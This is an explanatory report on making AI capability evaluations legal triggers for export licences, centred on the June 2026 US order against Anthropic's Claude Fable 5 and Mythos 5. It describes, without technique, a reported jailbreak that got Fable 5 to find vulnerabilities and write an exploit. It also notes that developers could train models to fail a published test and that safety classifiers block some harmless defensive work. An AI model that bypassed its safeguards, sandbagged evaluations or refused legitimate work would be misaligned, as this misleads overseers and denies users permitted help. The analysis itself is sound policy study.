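# Dangerous capability evaluations as legal triggers for export restrictions on AI models

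## How export controls work and what a capability evaluation is

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a licence from its government before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad or passes them to foreign nationals. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do serious harm or help someone do it, for instance by breaking into computer networks or guiding someone through making a biological weapon. A government could link the two by requiring a developer to get a licence before it lets foreigners use a model that scores above a set threshold on hacking tasks.

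As of December 2026, no published US export rule uses a capability evaluation to trigger restrictions, though parts of such a system exist. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its Claude models. The order applied to no other company. Executive Order 14409, from the same month, provides for a classified threshold of cyber capability. China's draft export catalogue of October 2026 contains numerical capability thresholds, but it is not binding until the government adopts it.

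### From product to licence

The relevant US export controls cover dual-use items, which *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) defines as commodities, software or technologies with both civilian and military applications. Congress gave these controls a permanent basis in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Before that, the governing statute kept expiring, and presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force for most of the period from 1994 to 2018.

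The Act leaves most of the detail to the executive. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations, which include a control list. Each entry on the list describes an item by its technical characteristics and has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. The numbers are a compact code. In 4E091, a former entry for AI model weights, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training; with the code to run them they make up the model, and anyone who holds the file can copy it.)

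An exporter first checks whether the regulations apply to its product. They usually do, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets their scope, covers every item located in the United States and every item of US origin wherever it is, with some exclusions. Being covered does not by itself mean that a product needs a licence. The exporter next classifies the product by comparing it with the entries on the list. A product that matches no entry goes into a residual class called EAR99, and most such products need no licence. Whether a licence is needed also depends on the destination, the end user and the end use, so even an unlisted product can need one if the buyer is, for example, a weapons programme.

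Exporters classify their own products. A company in doubt may ask BIS for a formal classification, but the government does not have to review a product before it ships. If a list entry for AI models depended on a test score, a developer could not know whether it was free to export a model until someone had run the test, and by default the developer would run it.

An exporter that needs a licence applies to BIS. Fergusson and colleagues describe the timetable. Commerce has nine days to grant the application, refuse it, return it, ask for more information or refer it to other departments. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and the rules treat a department's silence as consent. A department that objects can take the dispute through two committees to a board of cabinet secretaries, and then to the President. The agencies must finish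 within 90 days of registration, although the time taken by some steps doesn't count and the President has no deadline. The U.S. Code records Congress's hope that licensing will generally take 30 days. Leading AI developers replace their best models every few months, so an application that went through every stage could take up a fair part of a model's commercial life.

A refused applicant can argue foreign availability, meaning that buyers can get a comparable item from a source outside the control. Under the regulations, the foreign item must be of comparable quality and available in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective. The U.S. Code requires the Commerce Department to have a process for assessing foreign availability, and Fergusson and colleagues note that a successful argument can sometimes reverse a denial. For AI models, judging "comparable quality" would itself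 require an evaluation. The obvious choice would be to give Chinese rivals the same test that put the American model under control, and a close result would weaken the case for the control.

A person who wilfully breaks export control rules faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison for each violation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* puts the maximum civil fine, as of January 2025, at $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar a company from exporting altogether.

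The U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* makes it an offence to mislead Commerce or hide a material fact from it in an export matter. It also treats a statement made to obtain a licence as a continuing one, so the person who made it must notify Commerce on learning that a material fact has changed. A developer that reported a low evaluation score to get a licence, and months later got a much higher one from the same model, would probably have to tell Commerce.

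### Foreigners at home, and information already public

Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a deemed export, which the regulations treat as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A conversation can count as a release, and so can letting someone inspect the material. Fergusson and colleagues report that BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed export licence applications in 2019, about 4 per cent of all the applications it received, and that about 44 per cent of the 1,320 concerned Chinese nationals. AI laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so controlling a model's weights could require licences for the people who built it.

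Lawyers dispute how far these definitions fit AI. For example, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when it offers hosted access, which lets customers use a model through an app or programming interface while the weights stay on the provider's servers.

Published information falls outside the regulations. Software or technology counts as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on an open website is enough. As written, this exclusion means that a developer may need a licence for weights it keeps private but not for weights it releases to everyone. However, BIS can narrow the exclusion and has done so before. Some published encryption software is still controlled, as are files posted online that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a firearm.

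### What testers do

An evaluation begins with a set of tasks. In cybersecurity these are often "capture the flag" exercises, in which the tester builds a computer system with a known weakness and hides a string of text inside it, and the model has to break in and retrieve the string. Biology is harder to test because testers can't let a model help make a pathogen to see whether the attempt succeeds. They instead use substitutes, such as questions about why a laboratory procedure failed, and grade the model's answers against experts' answers.

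The tester also decides which tools the model can use. A model that can only write text will do worse at hacking than the same model with a command line, a code interpreter and the ability to read an error message and try something else. The number of attempts also matters. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 10 per cent, one attempt succeeds 10 per cent of the time, ten attempts succeed at least once 65 per cent of the time, and fifty attempts almost always succeed at least once. If the legal threshold were 50 per cent, the number of attempts the tester chose would determine whether this model crossed it. The law would therefore have to specify the number of attempts as well as the score.

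Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

Scoring is simple when a program can check whether the model found the hidden string. Long written answers need a grader, either a human expert or another model. Testers then interpret the score by comparing it with a baseline. In cybersecurity, the baseline may be how often, or how fast, human professionals solve the same tasks. In biology, testers sometimes run a controlled trial in which one group works with the model and another with only the internet. The difference between the groups' results is the model's "uplift". A model can answer most of the questions and still provide little uplift if people with a search engine do nearly as well.

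Developers run most of these tests themselves, usually before release, and publish summaries called system cards. The British and American governments also have specialist testing bodies. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department, so the American government's testers and export licensing officers answer to the same cabinet secretary. Private organisations also test models, including METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Outside testers generally depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

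### Capability and safeguards

A capability test measures the most a model can do when any safeguards are switched off or bypassed. Safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. A safeguard test of the same model leaves them on and measures how much effort an attacker needs to defeat them. A method for getting past safeguards is called a jailbreak.

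Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 show how far the results of capability tests and safeguard tests can diverge. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was open to general users with safeguards in place, while Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with certain safeguards lifted, for a more limited set of users. A capability test should give the same result for both, but a safeguard test would not. According to Anthropic, the government's concern in June was a reported jailbreak of Fable 5, which is a finding about safeguards.

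The test the law should use depends on what the developer is exporting. Someone who receives the weights can train away the refusals and leave out the filters, so the test should measure capability. With hosted access, the provider keeps the filters running and can close accounts, so the strength of the safeguards is a better indicator of the actual risk. Safeguard results can also go out of date without any change to the weights, because a stranger can post a new jailbreak overnight and the developer can block it the following week. A licence requirement tied to safeguards might have to switch on and off just as quickly.

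### How a score could lead to a licence requirement

The most familiar route would be a parameter in a list entry or a general rule. BIS already sets numerical thresholds for AI hardware. In November 2026 it began to require a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, rates at about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of these chips. Anyone with the specification sheet can calculate the same figure.

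A model has no specification sheet for hacking ability. The one entry BIS wrote for weights, 4E091, relied on the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can at least read from its own records. BIS never enforced it, and *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the same November rule, removed it. An entry based on an evaluation would create a problem that chip controls do not. If BIS published the test, developers could train their models on it or train them to fail it. If BIS kept the test secret, exporters could not classify their own products, which the system assumes they can do.

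A test result can also serve as evidence for an order to one company. Commerce can issue an is-informed letter, which tells the company that it needs a licence for specific transactions, without making a general rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024) explains that each letter states the items or activities it covers and the policy for reviewing applications, and that ignoring a letter carries the same penalties as any other breach. Officials don't need to set a parameter, so they can weigh a test score alongside intelligence reports or a rival firm's demonstration, and they can act within days.

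BIS sent is-informed letters to chip companies in 2022, shortly before it published general rules. The agency likes these letters more than exporters do. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023), a lawyer complains that the items in the letters are not on the control list and that their treatment is unequal.

It is less clear what a letter may cover. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), which considers the 2018 Act the most likely basis for the June order, describes the power as covering activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. BIS's guidance adds military end uses and other activities contrary to national security or foreign policy. A high score in biology connects readily to weapons of mass destruction, but a letter based on a high score in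 finding software flaws would need BIS's broader reading.

The remaining route is designation, in which an official body declares that a model belongs to a legal category, and rules that refer to the category impose duties. Executive Order 14409 creates one such category, the "covered frontier model", for models that cross its classified cyber threshold. Export law already designates foreign companies in a similar way. Once BIS puts a firm on its Entity List, everyone who deals with that firm must meet the listing's licence requirements, without having to judge the firm's conduct. An export rule could adopt the covered frontier model category in a single sentence, and BIS would not have to write its own test, but any mistakes the designating body made would carry over into the export rule.

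## The June 2026 licence order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government first required an export licence for a named AI model on 12 June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter covering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. He withdrew the requirement 18 days later. The result of a test of Fable 5's safeguards prompted the order, and further testing helped to end it. Officials used their discretion in responding to the result, and no published capability score or threshold determined their decisions.

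### From release to shutdown

Officials had talked about export controls on Anthropic before anyone reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The company announced the first Mythos model in April. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) explains that the model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks. Anthropic therefore first gave it to only 12 American technology and financial firms, so that they could repair their systems before attackers found the same flaws. About 40 more American software companies got access next. The government then approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to the Washington Post, one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China.

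Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request. According to the White House, the administration threatened export controls over the matter, but a source close to Anthropic said the company acted without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Post, also report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

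Anthropic released both models on 9 June, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that the government did not object.

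On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards. The White House asked the NSA to help review the report. The agency replied that it was possible to strip away Fable 5's guardrails, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026). On Friday, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes three calls that day between senior officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei failed to persuade them that the bypass was specific and posed less risk than a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards.

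Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that evening, Washington time. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report on the text, quotes the main demand, that Anthropic apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This included deemed exports, so it covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

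The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Its other models stayed available. A provider that already knew its customers' citizenship could have kept serving the American ones, so the disruption a licence trigger causes depends partly on record-keeping unrelated to the model.

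### The evidence about the safeguards

Amazon has said little in public. Its spokesperson told several news outlets that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share the details. Accounts of the test's origin differ. A source told Cai and Haslett that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback on the model. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy happened to mention the finding on a call about something else, and that White House officials urged him to take it to Bessent. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, having invested at least $13 billion. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials, but does not name them.

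Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in showing that the finding was minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards and that Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On the day of the order, Anthropic had described the flaws it saw in a demonstration as few, minor and already known.

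Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all of which Anthropic describes as less capable than Fable 5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. It names eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. In its June statement, Anthropic said other public models could find the flaws without any bypass.

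On the tasks in Amazon's report, Fable 5 provided little or no uplift over existing models. The Kimi K2.7 result is also relevant to foreign availability, because a foreign buyer could have got the same help from a Chinese developer.

The comparisons do not show what else the bypass could have unlocked. Amazon's researchers reported what they obtained, but an attacker might have used the same bypass to request something harder. A tester could check this by trying the bypass on tasks that Mythos 5 completes and weaker models fail. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but its post describes no such test.

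People on the government's side say that the bypass did reach those abilities. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser and now co-chair of a presidential advisory council, wrote on X that the jailbreak defeated the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) goes further, reporting that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Neither account includes test results. The NSA's review might settle the question, but the government has not released it.

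Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, is one of the few named outsiders to have read Amazon's report. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents, and that the researchers had obtained the sort of help the model was meant to give defenders. Anthropic chose to show it to her, so her view warrants some caution, but no official has publicly identified anything in the report that she missed. On the available evidence, the flaws Fable 5 found were ordinary, but it is still not known whether the same bypass could have led to something worse.

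### The government's reasons

The formal ground for the order was the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters report on Lutnick's letter relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies the regulation he relied on, which lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to such users. The firm accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give this finding some factual basis, but notes that nobody had previously used such grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

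According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic said that it received no specific details of the security concern and that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

Officials gave reporters other reasons, mostly anonymously. One, reported by CyberScoop, was that foreign adversaries could presumably do whatever American researchers had done. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak.

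A third explanation concerned the government's own defences. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cites an official who says the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. On this view, even a perfect repair to Fable 5 would not have been enough to bring it back.

One official came close to describing a capability threshold. The official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not pass the bar that Mythos had set, and that anything at "Mythos level or above" would have to go through the administration. The official did not explain what test would identify such a model or who would run it. Commerce had no official threshold to apply in June, because Executive Order 14409 was ten days old and agencies had until August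 to create its formal process for assessing cyber capabilities. The executive order was also voluntary and avoided licensing, though FOX Business's sources say the government had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be its first test case.

Sacks also attributed the order to Anthropic's behaviour. He wrote that officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that Amodei declined, and that the administration issued the order "reluctantly". A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the company had refused nothing, and that the first call included a demand to pull Fable 5 but no details of the problem. An official told The Information that the directive was specific to Anthropic's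 response and unlikely to extend to other companies.

These last remarks are the strongest evidence that the order was discretionary. If they are accurate, the same finding about the same model would not have led to a licence requirement had Amodei answered differently on the telephone. Under a legal trigger, the score would create the duty however cooperative or irritating the company had been. An official can reasonably consider a company's willingness to repair a fault, since a fault is less dangerous when someone is fixing it. But no capability evaluation measures that willingness, and another developer could not have learned from the order what it would have to do to avoid one.

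On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick asking for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the names of those who had prepared them (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had judged all models against the same standard, and what criteria it would use to restore access. They wanted answers by 26 June.

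### Mythos 5 comes back first

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by the next day. Officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible at present. Anthropic had said the same when it launched Fable 5. If the government had held to this condition, it would have kept Fable 5, and any other advanced model subject to the condition, off the market indefinitely.

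The shutdown took a tool away from people who defend networks. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who organised the letter, said the government had set a precedent that American models cannot do defensive security research. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June.

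Commerce first eased the order on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction. Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that he had found appropriate safeguards in place. Under the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees, and could let its own foreign employees use it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list held more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.

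So the version with fewer safeguards returned first. This makes sense if the government was worried about who would use the model, since it could approve a hundred known organisations by name but not the general public. A capability score would not explain it, because both versions should score the same on a capability test. Yet for four days the version with more safeguards needed a licence to reach an approved organisation's foreign staff, while the version with fewer did not.

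On the same day, OpenAI accepted similar limits without a published licence order. At the government's request, it released its next models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step.

### The new classifier and the end of the order

Testing played a clearer part in the return of Fable 5. The model's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block the reply when a request or an answer looks like harmful hacking. Anthropic sets them to also block some requests that are probably harmless. Because of this "safety margin", a jailbreak can get past a classifier without obtaining anything dangerous, and the company says Amazon's finding was such a case. It still trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the reported technique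 in over 99 per cent of cases.

That figure measures how well Anthropic repaired one known fault, not how Fable 5 would fare against a technique that nobody has reported yet. Anthropic's post also omits the number of trials and how much the testers varied the prompts. If 1 per cent of attempts got through, and attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice a provider can notice a run of blocked requests and close the account, and Anthropic says that the few answers which slip through may lack the detail an attacker needs. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9 per cent, which would cut that chance to about 10 per cent, but in its own post Anthropic claims only "over 99%".

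CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, also examined the safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's announcement is the only public source for CAISI's view. Days after the June executive order, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

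If Anthropic has described CAISI's view correctly, CAISI praised both the old and new safeguards. That is awkward for the government, because the old ones were in place on 12 June, when Commerce judged the risk unacceptable. CAISI's praise therefore cannot explain why Commerce had changed its mind by 30 June. The repair of the specific bypass might explain it, and so might Anthropic's promises.

Anthropic says that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When this happens, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. Some security professionals had already complained that the original safeguards blocked ordinary defensive work. Anthropic has not said how many more harmless requests it now blocks, so outsiders cannot judge whether the repair justifies the extra blocking. A developer can raise its blocking rate as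 high as it likes by refusing more requests, and a regulator who looked only at that rate would reward those refusals.

Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the letter cited an updated evaluation of diversion risk and Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. On X, Lutnick used the language of a licensing authority, writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

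Anthropic's own announcement makes more specific commitments. The company said it would give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers. It would tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and hand over the new safeguards for independent testing. It also promised computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and said it would work towards a voluntary industry standard, including a common scale for jailbreak severity.

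Some of this continued existing cooperation. Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and government testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards before it launched. Under the June executive order such cooperation is voluntary, but it is now somewhat less voluntary for Anthropic because Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. The conditions for doing so, which do not mention test scores, are that the company fails to meet its obligations or that circumstances change.

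## Whether export law reaches model weights and hosted access

The statute gives little support to the assumption in Lutnick's order that export law applies when a foreigner uses a model over the internet. *§ 4801. Definitions* in the U.S. Code defines an export as either the shipment or transmission of an item (a commodity, software or technology) out of the United States, or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. Sending a file of weights abroad fits this definition well, but answering a foreigner's question from an American server does not. Because a capability trigger can impose a licence requirement only on an export, a developer that keeps its weights in the United States and sells access might never need a licence, however high its model scored.

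### The 2025 entry for closed weights

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule mainly concerned chips, but it also created ECCN 4E091, an entry for the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private). According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the entry covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one) of training text, so a model that uses a trillion parameters on every token would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

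Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country. BIS also wrote a foreign direct product rule for them, a type of rule that extends US controls to certain items made abroad with American technology. It warned American cloud companies to look for signs of diversion when they trained an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign firm and then handed over the weights. Otherwise, a foreign company could have rented American computers through a subsidiary and moved the trained weights abroad.

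The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the entry by what models could do. Its rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cited intelligence assessments that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyber operations and assist mass surveillance. The number of training operations does not measure any of these capabilities, but a developer can estimate it before training begins, and BIS did not have to design a test for each danger.

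Training computation is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. As developers learn to get the same ability from less computation, dangerous models can fall below a fixed threshold. A model trained intensively on hacking tasks with half the threshold amount could be better at hacking than a general model just above the threshold. Better tools can also make a finished model more capable without adding to its training computation.

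BIS gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before that deadline, under the Trump administration, it announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster calls this a period of uncertainty, because BIS had promised not to enforce the rule but had not removed it from the regulations. BIS formally rescinded the entry only on 19 November 2026. Some commentators overlook this difference and give earlier dates for the rescission. Harvard Law Review dates it to May 2025, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, dates it to Trump's return to office. When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June, the control list therefore still contained an entry for model weights, but his department had said it would not enforce that entry, and he relied on other powers.

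Even without 4E091, BIS has jurisdiction over closed weights. They probably fall into the residual class EAR99, so most exports need no licence unless an end-use rule or an is-informed letter requires one. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers weights the "cleanest fit" for export control because they are the technology itself. But Mayer Brown raises a difficulty with the definition. Technology means information necessary to develop, produce or use some item, and Lutnick did not identify the items for which Anthropic's models are necessary. Commerce could answer that weights are necessary to run the AI system they belong to, or that weights and code together are simply software.

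If Lutnick had restricted only the weights, ordinary users of Fable 5 would have noticed nothing, because the weights never leave the provider's servers. The restriction would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, who, as Rozenshtein notes, might have included some of the people best placed to repair the fault.

### Weights that anyone can download

The 2025 entry did not cover models whose weights were freely available to the public, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. This matched the general exclusion for published material in the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. Weights that a developer posts publicly for download fall outside the regulations, even if the model scores high on a hacking evaluation.

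Adding a capability entry to the control list would not restrict published model weights, since the list applies only to items already subject to the regulations. BIS would also have to narrow the exclusion for published material, as it did for some encryption software. Even then, it could not recall the copies people had made. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate, because running a large model for many users takes a lot of them and each one has to be shipped.

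The exclusion covers software that "has been made available", so Commerce could argue that weights are still subject to control until the developer posts them, and could order the developer not to post them. Such an order would raise free speech questions that restricting a private sale of the same file would not.

Harvard Law Review suggests that the exclusion also gives Anthropic a "plausible out" because the public had wide access to its software. This argument looks weak, since the public could use Fable 5 but nobody outside the company could copy its weights and pass them on. It would also be awkward for Anthropic, because if letting people use a model amounts to distributing the software, then letting foreigners use it looks rather like an export.

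### Whether a prompt and a reply make an export

According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026), Lutnick's letter covered four kinds of transaction: sending the models out of the United States, sending them from one foreign country to another, transferring them within a foreign country, and releasing them to a foreign person in the United States. None of these plainly describes answering a prompt, but Mayer Brown reads the letter as treating remote access as a release. Lutnick's later conduct supports that reading, because he allowed approved organisations to give their foreign employees access to Mythos 5 that would otherwise have needed a licence.

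BIS took a different view of remote use in three earlier advisory opinions, which are written answers to companies' questions. Mayer Brown notes that industry has relied widely on these opinions and that BIS still has them on its website.

The first concerned companies that rent out computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) reasoned that the provider sends the customer no commodity, software or technology, so the service is outside the regulations and the provider need not ask about customers' nationality. The provider would be exporting if it also sent the customer controlled software, or unpublished manuals or advice on using the system. BIS added that Americans need a licence for any service that they know will directly assist chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, or missile work in certain countries, even if they export nothing.

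That rule on services would apply to a hosted model more easily than the theory in Lutnick's letter would, because it does not depend on an export. But as BIS described it in 2009, the rule did not cover hacking, and it depended on what the provider knew about the customer. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability. A high score on a biology evaluation shows that a model could help someone make a weapon, but not that any particular customer is probably trying to make one.

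The second opinion, from January 2011, dealt with a cloud company's own staff. Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* explains that letting foreign technicians maintain the servers would not count as a deemed export of customers' files. The company might still need a licence if the technicians could access other controlled technology, which at an AI company would most likely be the model weights.

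The third, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), deals with the situation closest to a hosted model. A company asked about an online store whose customers would run applications on its servers without downloading them. It wanted to know whether foreign government users would need a licence for encryption software that was on the control list. BIS answered that there was "no export of software" and so no basis for a licence requirement. Given that answer, it is hard to see why a Canadian needed a licence to use a chatbot that was not on the list.

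Commerce could argue that hosted AI models differ from the services in these opinions. BIS based each opinion on particular facts, and in 2009 it warned that other facts might lead to other obligations. The provider in the 2009 opinion could not see what its customers were running, whereas an AI developer supplies the program and often monitors conversations for misuse. The developer's program also writes new material instead of processing the customer's data in a predictable way. In the 2014 opinion, BIS accepted that there "may be export of technology" even where there was no export of software.

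Rozenshtein's second theory, which would use that gap, is that a model's answers might themselves be technology when they contain information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. An export would then occur whenever a foreign user received such an answer. Evaluations would matter most under this theory, because a capability test would help show whether the model could produce controlled information, and a safeguard test would help show how likely a foreign user was to get it.

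It is a poor justification for the June order, though. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter concerned the models themselves, mentioned no individual outputs, and did not specify which controlled items the outputs would help to make. Most chatbot answers have nothing to do with controlled items so, as Rozenshtein says, Commerce would have to defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution. It would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate the dangerous answers from the rest, a point on which the two sides disagreed.

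Commerce might instead rely on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to its models. The argument would be that access is equivalent to release if foreigners can copy a model's abilities by questioning it. Harvard Law Review counters that, for ordinary software, the deemed export rule covers only source code, which programmers write, even though people can sometimes work it out from object code, the form a computer runs. BIS also explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. Distillation is a stronger reason to restrict bulk use than to stop a foreigner from asking a single question.

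BIS's November 2026 rule, meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, takes a safer legal route by attaching the licence requirement to the chips themselves. A later change in how a data centre uses the chips can also require a licence, because the statutory definition of an in-country transfer includes a change of end use within a foreign country. BIS has no such basis for controlling a model that stays on an American server, because the model has never gone abroad.

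BIS was less cautious about data centres already serving these customers, telling them to get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legality of past arrangements contestable.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving Commerce clearer authority. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the Senate referred it to the Banking Committee. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* records no action after 13 January, and Mayer Brown still described the bill as pending on 30 June.

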